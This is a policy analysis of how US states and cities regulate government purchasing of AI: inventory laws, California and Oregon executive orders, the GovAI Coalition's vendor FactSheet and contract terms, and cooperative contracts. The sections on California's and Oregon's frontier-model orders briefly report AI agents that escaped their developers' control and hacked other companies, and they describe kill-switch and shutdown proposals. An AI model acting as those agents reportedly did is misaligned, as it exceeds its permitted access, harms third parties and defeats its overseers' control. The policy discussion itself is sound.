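| Date | Government | Law or order | Main instrument | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan. 2018 | New York City | Local Law 49 | Task force | Democratic mayor and council |
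| May 2018 | Vermont | Act 137 | Task force | Divided |
| May 2022 | Vermont | Act 132 | Inventory | Divided |
| June 2023 | Connecticut | Public Act 23-16 | Inventory and impact assessment | Democratic |
| June 2023 | Texas | House Bill 2060 | Inventory | Republican |
| Sept. 2023 | California | Executive Order N-12-23 | Purchasing guidelines | Democratic |
| Oct. 2023 | California | Assembly Bill 302 | Inventory of high-risk systems | Democratic |
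| May 2024 | Maryland | Senate Bill 818 | Inventory and impact assessment | Democratic |
| July 2024 | New Hampshire | House Bill 1688 | Forbidden uses | Republican |
| Dec. 2024 | New York | LOADinG Act | Inventory | Democratic |
| Jan. 31, 2025 | Texas | Governor's directive | Ban on DeepSeek | Republican |
| Feb. 10, 2025 | New York | Governor's directive | Ban on DeepSeek | Democratic |
| Feb. 11, 2025 | Virginia | Executive Order 46 | Ban on DeepSeek | Divided |
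| Mar. 2025 | Kentucky | Senate Bill 4 | Registry and oversight committee | Divided |
| May 2025 | Montana | House Bill 178 | Forbidden uses | Republican |
| June 2025 | Texas | Senate Bill 1964, House Bill 149 | Assessment, disclosure, forbidden uses | Republican |
| Mar. 30, 2026 | California | Executive Order N-5-26 | Vendor certification, as a recommendation | Democratic |
| Sept. 23, 2026 | Oregon | Executive Order 26-26 | Third-party review, as a proposal | Democratic |

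By the end of 2025, at least seven states had passed laws requiring AI inventories. When those laws passed, Democrats controlled California, Connecticut, Maryland and New York, Republicans controlled Texas, and Vermont and Kentucky had divided government. Connecticut, Maryland and Texas had also passed laws on assessments. At least six states had banned DeepSeek, four of them under Republican governors. These counts are minimums because other states have set similar rules by executive order or agency policy, which are harder to find than statutes.

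Inventories therefore look less partisan than the policies that DellaVigna and Kim studied for the 2010s, though seven states are too few to be sure. One likely reason is that an inventory binds the state's own agencies and costs vendors almost nothing, so industry has little reason to oppose it. Rules that impose requirements on vendors have spread much less. Through 2025, California was the only state in the table whose rule had led to a questionnaire for bidders, and vendor certification has so far gone no further than California's recommendations.

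### California's purchasing orders

Most of California's rules for buying AI come from Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-12-23 of September 6, 2023. The order required agencies to list their high-risk uses of generative AI, and the technology and purchasing departments to write guidelines for buying it. The guidelines were due in January 2024 and came out that March. California is the state others are most often said to copy, but its guidelines were to build on two federal documents, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework.

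A month after the order, Newsom signed Assembly Bill 302, which requires the Department of Technology to inventory high-risk automated decision systems, whether or not they use generative AI. The state reported no such systems one year and six the next, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

The guidelines grew into the risk forms and bidder questionnaire that California's buyers now use. Buyers make the first risk rating themselves. For purchases through the state's shared contracts, the California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology (IT) Shared Services (SITeS) Procurement Process* tells staff who rate a use as low-risk to keep the form on file instead of submitting it, and to proceed. If a buyer underrates a tool's risk, no one therefore checks the rating until an auditor asks for the file.

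In Executive Order N-5-26 of March 30, 2026, Newsom tried to move from questions about products to statements about companies. Vendors would attest to their policies on illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights. Civil rights is the broadest of these subjects, since it covers free speech, voting, human autonomy and protections against unlawful detention and surveillance.

Ropes & Gray reads California's order N-5-26 as leading to certifications that vendors would have to give, though it calls the order "legally modest." The text is even more modest than that reading suggests. It calls for certifications that "may be incorporated" into contracting and refers to "allowing" companies to attest, which could describe either a voluntary statement or a condition of bidding. It does not mention test results or any outside check on what a vendor signs. Akin Gump notes that the order applies to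 vendors nationwide if they want to sell to California agencies.

A less noticed part of the order has more force. It calls for recommendations on suspending or excluding contractors that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. A vendor could sign a certification and ignore it unnoticed for years, but it could not easily hide a judgment against it. However, few AI disputes reach a judgment, and a company can settle to avoid one. A separate clause, on companies the federal government labels supply-chain risks, concerns the limits of state power more than the spread of rules.

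The departments' recommendations on certification were due by July 28, 2026, but the order did not require anyone to publish them. In September, another of Newsom's AI orders listed N-5-26 among the state's achievements but did not mention any resulting certification. Until a certification appears in a solicitation or contract, vendors have nothing new to sign and other states can copy only the idea.

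### From buying AI to regulating its developers

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, dated September 18, 2026, concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. It cites N-5-26, the order on state purchasing issued less than six months earlier, but sets no terms for state purchases itself. It would affect frontier developers even if California never bought anything from them.

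California's Senate Bill 1047, of 2024, would have required frontier developers to undergo annual audits and report incidents within 72 hours, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). It would also have required them to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then in 2025 signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, which relies on companies publishing their safety frameworks and reporting serious incidents. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two more laws he signed in early September 2026. They provide for independent verification organizations, which would examine AI systems for safety, and a state registry of AI auditors.

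N-9-26 gave the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria for becoming a verification organization. It also asked the agency for advice, by November 16, 2026, on four possible changes to the law:

- placing verification organizations inside the large developers' laboratories to carry out audits;
- having them check the safety documents that developers already file;
- requiring a "kill switch," a means of shutting a model down, and testing it regularly;
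- widening the incidents that companies must report to include loss of control over a model.

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill that Newsom vetoed two years earlier. The order's preamble cites recent news of people apparently trying to make bioweapons with AI products, and of AI agents that defeated their makers' security and hacked other companies, in some cases for months before anyone noticed.

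The resulting report, released on November 18, went beyond the four questions, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). N-9-26 had asked about checking AI companies' own documents, but the report recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies. It also proposed letting the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The recommendations that the governor's office listed would apply to developers regardless of who their customers are.

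On December 1 Newsom announced another order, planned for the following week, that would let agencies start preparing for AI safety laws the legislature has not yet passed (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Newsom is about to leave office. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has called the November report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to work with the legislature on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. If he does, these rules will rest on statutes that a later governor cannot cancel, a protection that N-5-26's certifications lack.

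### Oregon, five days later

On September 23, 2026, five days after N-9-26, Governor Kotek issued Executive Order 26-26, "Establishing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Procurement Standards for State Government." The order directs the state's chief information officer to develop criteria for adequate third-party safety review, according to a governor's office release reproduced in *Oregon executive order advances AI safety, oversight* (Whole Community News, 2026). It also tells the state to assess whether a "kill switch" requirement for frontier models would be viable. *Gov. Tina Kotek orders new AI safety standards for Oregon state agencies* (Porter, 2026) reported that the order applies to frontier models that the executive branch buys and uses. Oregon thus took up as purchasing questions two ideas that California was considering as regulation.

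At first sight, there is a strong case that Oregon imitated California. Both states' orders pair outside review with a kill switch, and both ask for a study of the switch rather than requiring one. The orders came less than a week apart. The two states are neighbors under Democratic control, and in DellaVigna and Kim's simulation Oregon was one of the states most likely to adopt a Californian policy. If Oregon did borrow from California, it was imitating rather than learning in Shipan and Volden's sense, because California had no results to learn from yet. Its verification organizations did not exist, and it had only just asked whether a kill switch would work.

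Alternatively, both governors may have reacted to the same events. Kotek's release cites models that show the potential to "break containment" and threaten cybersecurity, AI executives' calls for a slowdown, and federal inaction. N-9-26 makes the same three points, as does the Governor of Virginia's *Executive Order 22* (2026), which Abigail Spanberger, another Democrat, issued at about the same time. The Virginia order cites AI models that escaped their companies' control and damaged other businesses, foreign actors seeking biological weapons, and industry leaders asking for regulation. Teale (2026), in *Governors take major actions on AI*, reported it together with California's order on September 23.

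Virginia faced the same incidents and had a governor of the same party, but responded differently. Spanberger's order is mostly about data centers. Its main response to the AI incidents is a rapid-response task force supported by a policy planning unit. New York City and Vermont had also chosen task forces in 2018. The incidents therefore explain why three governors acted in the same month, but not why two of them, including Oregon's, chose outside review and a kill switch.

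The comparison does not prove that Oregon copied N-9-26. Shutdown requirements and outside audits had been publicly debated since SB 1047 in 2024, and Kotek mentioned that AI companies were starting to make their own safety proposals. Oregon's staff could have taken both remedies from that debate. Five days is also very little time to write an order that changes how a state buys software, so some of the work had probably begun before Newsom signed. Oregon's statewide AI policy, which took effect on June 16, already required agencies to build human oversight into their use of AI (State of Oregon, 2026). The governor's release describes EO 26-26 as extending such requirements to frontier models.

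On balance, the incidents best explain the timing, and California's kill-switch study more likely than not prompted Oregon's, since the phrase and the request for a study match so closely. Oregon seems to have decided on its own to use purchasing. Kotek described the order as what executive authority allowed until the Oregon Legislature and Congress could pass comprehensive standards. A governor can set terms for state agencies' purchases without a vote, and Oregon has no equivalent of SB 53 to tighten. N-5-26 had already called procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior," so California may have suggested the approach, but Kotek could have reached it independently.

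The next evidence will come from Oregon's implementation proposal, which the chief information officer must send to the governor by December 22, 2026. The governor must also reconsider every three months whether the order is still necessary. The proposal will have to define "adequate" review more than four months before California must publish its criteria for verification organizations, so Oregon cannot simply adopt them. Oregon could write its own test, accept reviews by private evaluators, or promise to recognize whichever organizations California later approves. The last option would be the clearest sign of dependence on California, because Oregon's vendors would then need a reviewer chosen by California.

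## Shared templates and shared contracts among cities

Oregon and California wrote separate orders even where their ideas overlapped. Cities more often share the same text, because few purchasing offices have a lawyer or privacy specialist with time to draft AI rules. A city can copy a template or join a contract that another government has already negotiated. Neither requires state legislators to be involved, and often no elected body votes.

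### Surveillance ordinances and their model bill

Cities were borrowing rules for buying technology well before ChatGPT. In June 2016, Santa Clara County, California, passed an ordinance requiring its departments to get the elected board's approval before acquiring surveillance technology. That September, the American Civil Liberties Union launched Community Control Over Police Surveillance, a campaign for a similar model bill. More than twenty cities and counties have since adopted ordinances of this kind, including Seattle, Oakland and San Diego. Counts differ, partly because some laws only require the police to publish information.

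Under the model bill, a department must win the council's approval at a public hearing before it seeks money for a surveillance tool, acquires one or puts one to a new use. Before the hearing, it must publish a report on the tool's costs and likely effects on civil rights, and a policy that limits how staff may use the tool and its data. The council should approve the tool only if its benefits outweigh those costs, and the department must report on it every year afterward. Even a free tool needs approval, so the bill would cover a gift like Palantir's software in New Orleans, which ordinary purchasing rules miss. But the bill covers AI only when it is used for surveillance, as in face recognition or predictive policing, so it would not apply to a benefits chatbot.

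Later cities kept much of this structure but changed who makes the decisions and which technologies the rules cover. Oakland sends proposals to a standing privacy commission before the council sees them. Seattle exempted police body cameras and traffic-enforcement cameras. New York City's 2020 POST Act requires the police to publish impact and use policies but gives the council no vote on the technology. San Francisco added a ban on face recognition by city departments in May 2019, and Oakland and Berkeley passed similar bans within months.

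Some cities have also loosened their rules. In March 2024 San Francisco's voters let the police use a new tool for up to a year before submitting a policy for it, and San Diego narrowed its 2022 ordinance in 2024. A study that recorded only whether a city had an ordinance would treat New York and Oakland alike, although of the two, only Oakland's council can refuse a purchase.

### How the GovAI Coalition grew

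Each of those ordinances needed a council majority, but the GovAI Coalition, a network that San José launched in 2023, shares documents that staff can adopt on their own. According to the coalition, companies hesitated to answer when San José's staff asked about privacy and data use. Colleagues in other governments had the same trouble, so San José proposed that they work together, reasoning that a company that ignores one city may respond if hundreds of governments ask.

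About 50 agencies joined the GovAI Coalition's first video call in November 2023. By January 25, 2024, Gehami, Doty and Jacquez (2024), who ran the project for San José, counted 140. The coalition went public on March 13 with an open letter and a set of templates. Its working groups had written the templates in four months and aligned them with federal guidance of the time. The templates included an AI policy, a manual for carrying it out, an incident response plan, a vendor disclosure form (the AI FactSheet) and a contract addendum (the vendor agreement). GovAI Coalition (2025) reported over 850 agencies and 2,500 individual members in August 2025. By spring 2026 the coalition had more than 900 agencies and 3,000 members.

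On April 7, 2026, San José's council voted unanimously to turn the GovAI Coalition into an independent nonprofit, according to Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*. Khaled Tawfik, the city's chief information officer and the coalition's board chair, told the council that being a city initiative limited the coalition's ability to grow and raise money. The change was expected to take about nine months, until early 2027, with a temporary sponsor handling the finances and the Packard Foundation paying for the transition. Government officials will still make up the board, but no city, including San José, will have a reserved seat. The coalition planned to report on its progress at its December summit, according to Andrews (2026), *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*. Independence should make the templates less vulnerable to a change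 of mayor or a budget cut in one city, though it makes them depend on donors instead.

### The AI FactSheet, field by field

The FactSheet borrows from earlier forms. Researchers at IBM proposed "FactSheets" for AI services in 2019 as a kind of supplier's declaration. San José then used its own *Vendor FactSheet for Algorithmic Systems*, which asks a vendor to "describe the data used to train the model." The coalition's version also asks whether the vendor obtained all of that data legally and holds full licenses for it, a question that became much more pressing with generative AI. The table follows the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*.

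| Field | What the vendor has to state |
|---|---|
| Vendor, system, overview | Names and a short summary |
| Purpose | Each function, with configuration options and default settings |
| Intended domain | The field in which agencies should use the system |
| Training data | The data, how often the vendor adds more, and its legal status |
| Test data | The data and conditions used in testing |
| Model information | The general type of model, such as a large language model |
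| Update procedure | How often models change, and whether the buyer can stay on the current one |
| Inputs and outputs | What goes in, what comes out, and which other systems it connects to |
| Performance metrics | The measures, the current results, and how users can monitor them |
| Bias | The biases the tool exhibits and how it handles them |
| Robustness | How it treats outliers, and whether staff corrections feed back into it |
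| Optimal conditions | Where it works best, and any minimum number of records |
| Poor conditions | Its limits, the errors it can make and what makes them likelier |
| Explanation | How it explains its predictions, and who can understand them |
| Jurisdiction | Considerations under local, state or industry rules |
| Data protection | The security frameworks and certifications the vendor meets |

In a second part, on safeguards, the vendor explains how it monitors the tool for problems, whether a person can override its outputs, and how it manages bias. It also states whether anyone has studied the tool's accuracy or its effects on different groups, and whether the agency may read the study. The remaining questions cover how an agency can report problems, whether people with disabilities can use the tool, and the company's general policy on responsible AI.

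Several fields cover problems that are hard to spot after a purchase. The question about default settings could reveal an AI feature that is switched on when the software arrives. The answer to the update question shows whether the model an agency reviewed could be replaced without the agency's agreement. In the bias field, vendors are asked which biases a tool has, not whether it has any, so an answer of "none" is a claim that a reviewer can challenge.

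However, the vendor chooses how precise to be. The performance field doesn't specify a measure or require a test on public data, so one vendor's entry, "90% response accuracy based on internal testing," counts as a complete answer. It tells a buyer very little, because the buyer doesn't know the test questions or what counted as a correct response.

Kuehnert and colleagues scored 39 completed FactSheets from 1 to 3 with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. Sixteen earned the top score on intended use and its limits. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data because they disclosed little or nothing useful. Twenty-one reported no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned some way of measuring performance. The fields that describe the product are therefore much more informative than the fields a city would need to compare two products.

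### The vendor agreement

A FactSheet on its own is a set of statements, and the coalition mainly checks submitted sheets for completeness. The vendor agreement is meant to make the statements enforceable. According to the GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024), it contains ten provisions that an agency can attach to a request for proposals and then to the final contract.

One provision requires the vendor to submit a FactSheet and keep it up to date. Without this requirement, a system update could make the form inaccurate a month after the city signed. The vendor must also explain how the system generates its outputs, which goes further than the FactSheet's question about whether the system explains its predictions. The vendor only has to describe bias on the form, but the agreement requires it to demonstrate that it manages bias effectively.

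The agreement also covers performance. A contractual duty can give a city grounds to complain when a system works badly, whereas an accurate answer on a form would not. Other provisions cover the role of people in checking what the system does and the response to incidents such as a leak of confidential information or repeated wrong answers. San José's own AI policy calls for following the city's incident response plan when an AI system is involved in an incident.

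Audit provisions may be the most valuable ones for a buyer, because the others rely on information that the vendor controls and an audit lets someone else test that information. How useful an audit is depends on details that each city has to settle, such as who pays, how much notice the vendor gets, and whether the auditor can examine the model or only the paperwork.

The coalition expects agencies' legal, purchasing and IT staff to customize the agreement, so two cities that both say they use it may have quite different contracts. One might keep all ten provisions while another drops auditing because a vendor objects. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* lists the agreement beside model clauses from the European Union and Australia, and warns that terms vendors cannot meet may prolong negotiations or cause them to fail. Bidders can price the addendum's duties into their offers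 if it is in the request for proposals, but a city that introduces it after choosing a winner has less leverage.

### Membership, adoption and use

An agency can join the coalition by filling in a registration form, without adopting a policy, asking a vendor for a FactSheet or attaching the agreement to a contract. The coalition's growth therefore doesn't by itself show that its rules have spread, though it is often taken as a sign that they have. Membership gives staff access to meetings and templates, so it measures the opportunity to copy. Shipan and Volden's learning variable similarly measured opportunity, by how many people lived under an antismoking law.

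The membership total also counts agencies, not governments. The public list in the GovAI Coalition's *Join the Coalition* names over 600 agencies, with six entries for Los Angeles County and its departments and two each for Milwaukee and Corpus Christi. The list includes a cemetery district, a mosquito-control district, and governments in Canada, Chile, Australia and New Zealand. The United States has about 90,000 local governments, counting school and special districts, so even 900 separate member governments would be about 1 percent of them, though the members include many of the largest cities.

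An agency adopts a document when it makes the text part of its own rules. Sacramento County and Washington, D.C., are clear cases. Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet*, which the county keeps with its administrative policies, uses the GovAI Coalition's questions word for word in several fields and keeps a footnote crediting IBM. The DC government's *AI Procurement Handbook* includes a step called "AI Factsheet for Third Party Systems," which is nearly the exact title of another version of the coalition's form, the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*. The handbook also cites the coalition's guide for buyers of generative AI. Copying is by far the most likely explanation for both overlaps.

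A shared name alone is weaker evidence of copying. The State Bar of California's *Vendor AI FactSheet* (2026) opens with questions about whether a vendor uses AI in its product, in internal work that touches the bar's data, or in other internal work. The coalition's form starts differently and doesn't cover a vendor's internal use in this way. The State Bar may have borrowed the title and written new questions, or taken the term from general use. Forms also spread through professional associations. ICMA's *AI FactSheet* (2025) reprints the coalition's form for the city and county managers who belong to that association, so a town may copy the form without dealing with the coalition.

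The number of agencies that have adopted a template is unknown. In March 2024 the coalition set a target of 100 agencies with policies or practices based on its templates within a year. Its August 2025 slides mention members who created such policies, but give figures only for the contracts and use cases that members had shared. With over 850 agencies on the list, adoption by 100 is plausible, but the coalition has not published a result.

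It is even harder to establish whether a FactSheet was used in a purchase. The coalition aimed to have 200 FactSheets in its vendor registry by March 2025 but had just over 50 that August. Kuehnert and colleagues, working with the coalition, obtained 39 that vendors had submitted by October 2025, some of which were not public. Yet they report that more than 300 public organizations and hundreds of vendors use the form.

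Both could be true, because a vendor can send a FactSheet to one city during a purchase and never submit it to the registry. A FactSheet in the registry may also be unrelated to any purchase. According to the GovAI Coalition, vendors have to complete one to join the coalition, and those who enter the registry pledge to complete one for the AI systems they intend to sell to governments. Some vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they saw the form as a way to get noticed by customers. The registry therefore can't show how many purchases involved the form.

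| Stage | What an agency has to do | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Register | Over 900 agencies, April 2026 |
| Adoption | Make a template part of its own rules | Individual cases, such as Sacramento County |
| Use | Obtain answers and review them, or attach clauses to a contract | San José's review process, interviews, and a reported 300 organizations |

Even an agency that has adopted a form may seldom use it. San José's policy directs its finance department to ask vendors to disclose AI in every solicitation, but vendors must meet the city's fuller requirements only when its privacy officer asks. This makes sense for a city with a dedicated privacy team, which can focus on high-risk systems. A town that copied the policy without such staff might never ask vendors to meet the fuller requirements. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization,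 has proposed that states require fact sheets before they award or renew a contract. That would require agencies to use the forms they adopt, though it would not improve vendors' answers.

### Contracts that other governments can join

A template affects a purchase only if the buyer uses it. With cooperative purchasing, the terms come with the contract, because the lead government has already settled them in a master agreement with each winning vendor. If the lead government's lawyers secure a ban on training models with public data, a small town that buys through the agreement gets the ban without needing its own lawyer. Otherwise, the town has no ban unless it can negotiate an addition.

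The largest arrangement among states is NASPO ValuePoint, run by the National Association of State Procurement Officials. A lead state conducts the solicitation with help from purchasing staff in other states. Each state that wants to join signs a participating addendum with the vendor, in which it can add its own terms. It can usually open the contract to its cities and schools as well. Missouri's statewide contract for cloud and software products runs through NASPO, according to the Missouri Office of Administration. When a vendor adds AI features to such software, the features may be governed by terms that another state negotiated before they existed. The addendum is a joining state's main chance to update those terms.

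Cooperatives have also begun to buy AI directly. TXShare, the cooperative program of the North Central Texas Council of Governments, which serves the Dallas–Fort Worth area, ran two competitions. TXShare's page *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Solutions for Public Sector Entities* describes the larger one, which covers software and its installation and support. The other covers consulting. In July 2025 TXShare announced that it had received 108 bids and approved 77 suppliers, 42 for software and 35 for consulting. A company approved for both would count twice, so there may be fewer than 77 separate firms.

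Any local government or nonprofit in the fifty states can use these contracts for free, without issuing its own request for proposals, after signing a standard agreement with TXShare, which usually takes one business day. TXShare describes the list as rigorously vetted, but it approved 71 percent of the bids, which is not very selective. The list also covers suppliers for more than 70 uses of AI, and a financially sound, honestly priced company can still sell a product that is a poor choice for screening benefit claims in a particular county. A city that uses the list in place of its own impact assessment would skip the questions that depend on local use.

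TXShare signs a master agreement with each supplier, and the one with Readyly runs until May 31, 2027. The terms of such an agreement could reach buyers across the country without any of their councils or purchasing staff adopting a rule. A study of rule adoption would miss this. Text-reuse analysis would find identical clauses in many cities' files, but these would reflect a single decision in Texas, and the governments that joined may have done so for the price or the speed.

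Sourcewell, a Minnesota cooperative whose contracts are open to thousands of public bodies and nonprofits in the United States and Canada, has also awarded contracts for help with adopting AI, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Readiness, Implementation, and Support Services*. Proposals were due by November 2024. Sourcewell took proposals until June 17, 2026 for a broader competition covering AI platforms and services, *Enterprise Artificial Intelligence*.

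The GovAI Coalition has tried to connect its work to these contracts. According to its slides, a committee set a goal of up to three cooperative agreements within a year. Its main product has been a library, hosted by the procurement company Pavilion, where members post contracts that others can join or copy. The coalition's August 2025 slides put the number of contracts at over 50 in one place and over 100 in another.

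Contracts listed in Pavilion's *GovAI Coalition Contract Hub* do not necessarily contain the coalition's clauses. An early 2025 version of the hub showed three contracts as examples, a Texas state contract for AI services with the consulting firm EY and two Sourcewell contracts for tracking vehicle fleets. The Sourcewell contract numbers suggest a solicitation in February 2021, three years before the coalition published its vendor agreement. A city that joins either Sourcewell contract gets terms written for an older market, unless the parties have since amended them.

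The North Central Texas Council of Governments, Sourcewell and the Texas Department of Information Resources, which signed the EY contract, are all members of the coalition. If one of them wrote the coalition's provisions on FactSheets and audits into its next AI solicitation, every government that joined the resulting contracts would get those provisions automatically. For now, each member that wants them has to attach them to its own purchases and persuade the vendor to sign.

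## Where the rules agree and where they conflict

Rules can converge, or become more similar over time, in three ways. Governments can choose the same instrument, such as an impact assessment. They can adopt the same wording. Or their staff can follow the same practice, asking vendors for the same evidence and rejecting the same products. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, two cities that join the same cooperative contract get identical clauses, but one may enforce them while the other does not.

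### Instrument, wording and practice

Texas and Oregon both require an assessment of risky AI systems, but they differ on who conducts it, what it contains and what is made public. In Texas, either the agency or its vendor conducts the assessment under three headings, and the result is confidential, according to the text in CounselStack's *Texas Statutes* (2025). Under the State of Oregon's *Higher-risk use cases requirements* (2026), the agency must conduct the assessment itself, include a testing plan and publish a plain-language summary of two to three pages.

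Oregon and California use some of the same wording in their AI risk documents. The State of Oregon's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives "water treatment ratios, load-bearing specifications for bridges" as examples of data behind safety decisions. The California Department of Technology's risk form, which is ten months older, gives the same examples in the same order. Oregon probably copied them from California, although its framework does not list the form among its references and both states may have used a third document.

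California and Oregon use the same words but reach different decisions. Both states' documents mention internal chatbots for "resource finding and process advice." California rates them as moderate risk, so an agency must consult the Department of Technology before it awards a contract. Oregon rates them as lower-risk and requires only one form. California also rates a chatbot for the public as moderate risk, but Oregon rates it as higher-risk and requires the signature of the state's chief information officer (CIO).

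Practice can vary even within a state. California's general policy requires agencies to send every completed risk form to the Department of Technology, whatever the rating, but under its procedure for shared contracts, staff are to keep low-risk forms on file.

San José and Oregon review AI purchases in similar ways but use different forms. In both, specialists outside the buying department screen requests, let minor uses through quickly and examine risky ones more closely. San José's vendor form describes a product field by field, while Oregon's form has six questions for the agency about one proposed use.

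Rules can also use the same phrase to mean different things. EdTX's *Texas K-12 AI Compliance Guide* (2026) lists a "Kill-Switch Mandate," which requires school districts to have protocols for disabling any AI system immediately. California's Executive Order N-9-26 uses "kill switch" to mean a way to shut down a frontier model. A Texas district can comply by switching off its own software, even if the underlying model keeps running for other users.

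### Five rules in force

The differences are easiest to see in five rules that agencies already follow: Oregon's policy 107-004-190, California's generative AI purchasing rules, Connecticut's Public Act 23-16, the Texas rules under Senate Bill 1964, and San José's review process. The Texas Department of Information Resources added an AI code of ethics and minimum standards to the state's rules in February 2026, the trade outlet GovTech reported.

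| | Oregon | California | Connecticut | Texas | San José |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | Generative and agentic AI | Generative AI | AI, including systems that learn from data | AI that makes or controls important decisions | AI and other algorithmic systems |
| What triggers review | Any use beyond pre-approved tools | Any purchase or renewal, and free tools that handle state data | A plan to start using a system | Use in an important decision | A staff request |
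| Who does the assessment | The agency | The agency's CIO | The agency | The agency or the vendor | The privacy office |
| Main exemption | Older predictive and rule-based systems | Listed low-risk purchases | No advance assessment for systems in use before February 2024 | Narrow or preparatory tasks | Low-risk uses need no vendor FactSheet |
| Publication | Summaries for higher-risk systems and an annual report | Completed form confidential | Inventory public | Assessment confidential | Public register |
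| Main consequence of failure | Staff may not use the system | Bidder may lose the bid or contract | Agency may not start using the system | State can demand the assessment | No approval |

The rules differ in whether they describe AI by its output, how it works or how it is used. California's purchasing manual, the California Department of General Services' *GenAI Procurement Policy & Procedures* (2025), covers systems that can generate "derived synthetic content, including text, images, video, and audio." Connecticut's definition is based on how the software works and includes systems that can "learn from experience." In Texas, the Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964* bases its strictest duties on use, applying them to a system intended to make a consequential decision by itself or to be a "controlling factor" in one. San José's older vendor form refers to "Algorithmic Systems," a phrase that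 could include simple scoring software.

California has the widest trigger for the products it covers. Its rules apply at any price, and to free tools if staff enter state data. They are so broad that California's State Administrative Manual, in *Artificial Intelligence Introduction*, exempts purchases of staplers, mops and hammers from the risk assessment. Oregon instead has approved Microsoft's Copilot Chat for all employees and requires approval from its central technology office for any other generative or agentic tool.

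Texas's exemptions are the hardest to apply. A system is exempt from heightened scrutiny if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves on work that a person has finished, or does a "preparatory task" for an assessment. These exemptions, passed by a Republican legislature, closely match the wording of the EU's AI Act but not California's. But the Texas law also counts a system as a controlling factor if it is "capable of altering the outcome" of a decision. Software that decides which claims staff examine is preparatory, yet it can alter the outcome for a family whose claim it selects.

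California's penalties are the most direct for vendors. A bidder that does not disclose generative AI may be disqualified, and the California Department of General Services warns on its bidder form that missing answers may void a contract. In Oregon and Connecticut, the rule mainly restricts the agency, which may not use a system until it has done its own work. The Texas section on assessments gives the state a right to a copy of each assessment but sets no fine.

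### How a definition decides what is reviewed

Oregon Enterprise Information Services' *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026) defines AI broadly to include any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. But the policy applies only to generative systems and agentic systems, which pursue goals and take actions with little human involvement. It excludes systems that "use only data analytics, statistical modeling or machine learning," and notes that agencies have used many kinds of non-generative decision systems for years.

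Suppose a vendor offers a tool that screens claims for public aid. A machine-learning model trained on past cases scores each claim, and staff check the claims with the highest scores. Under Oregon's policy, this tool needs no review. If the vendor adds a language model that summarizes each claim, the tool becomes a generative one that handles confidential data, so it is higher-risk and needs the state CIO's approval. The addition does not change the scores, which determine whose payment is delayed.

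California's purchasing rules make nearly the same distinction, although the state's separate inventory of high-risk decision systems might include the scoring version. Connecticut would require an assessment of either version, and San José's process could cover both.

Oregon has practical reasons for starting small. Its framework has a section headed "Crawl, before you walk or run," and a rule that covered every regression model and spreadsheet would overwhelm a small review office. But a system's age is poor evidence that it is safe. Michigan's MiDAS, which produced false fraud flags, started years before ChatGPT. A similar system in Oregon would fall outside the policy unless it included generative or agentic AI. The exclusion also gives vendors a reason to leave out the summary, even when staff would find it useful.

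### What pulls the texts together

The strongest common source is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary federal guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Oregon labels each part of its public summary with the matching NIST function. California requires agencies to check that vendors of moderate- and high-risk tools comply with the framework. GovTech reported that the proposed version of the Texas code of ethics "draws heavily" on it. Washington State's governor ordered WaTech, the state's technology agency, to base its purchasing guidelines on the NIST framework and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the same two documents that California's 2023 order named.

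These similarities would appear even if no state had read another's rules. They are also shallower than they look, because the framework directs organizations to measure bias but doesn't set an acceptable level. Two agencies can therefore both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same tool.

Shared templates, such as the GovAI Coalition's, and advisory firms also spread the same text. Oregon's list of vendor safeguards contains what looks like a leftover drafting note that mentions advice from the research firms Gartner and Info-Tech. Firms like these sell similar guidance to many governments.

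Repeat vendors probably have a similar effect, though the evidence is thinner. Oregon requires disclosure of a "model and system card," a type of document that AI developers already publish. When agencies accept documents that vendors already have, the vendors' format becomes the common one. This saves agencies and vendors work, but the developer chooses most of what the card covers.

### What pulls them apart

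Party control shows most clearly in how the rules word fairness requirements. Oregon's framework has a category for "Bias, Fairness, Justice and Inclusion" and mentions Tribal data sovereignty. California requires staff to review generative AI inputs and outputs against principles of diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Texas requires an outline of the risks of "unlawful harm," which limits the assessment to harms the law already forbids. But party is only part of the explanation, since Connecticut's Democratic legislature also based its test on unlawful discrimination.

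Existing procurement codes keep governments' wording different even where their officials agree. The State of California's *GenAI disclosure and contract language* forbids changes to the state's standard terms without the state's approval, and it also fixes the disclosure paragraph for solicitations. A California agency that preferred the GovAI Coalition's wording could not use it instead.

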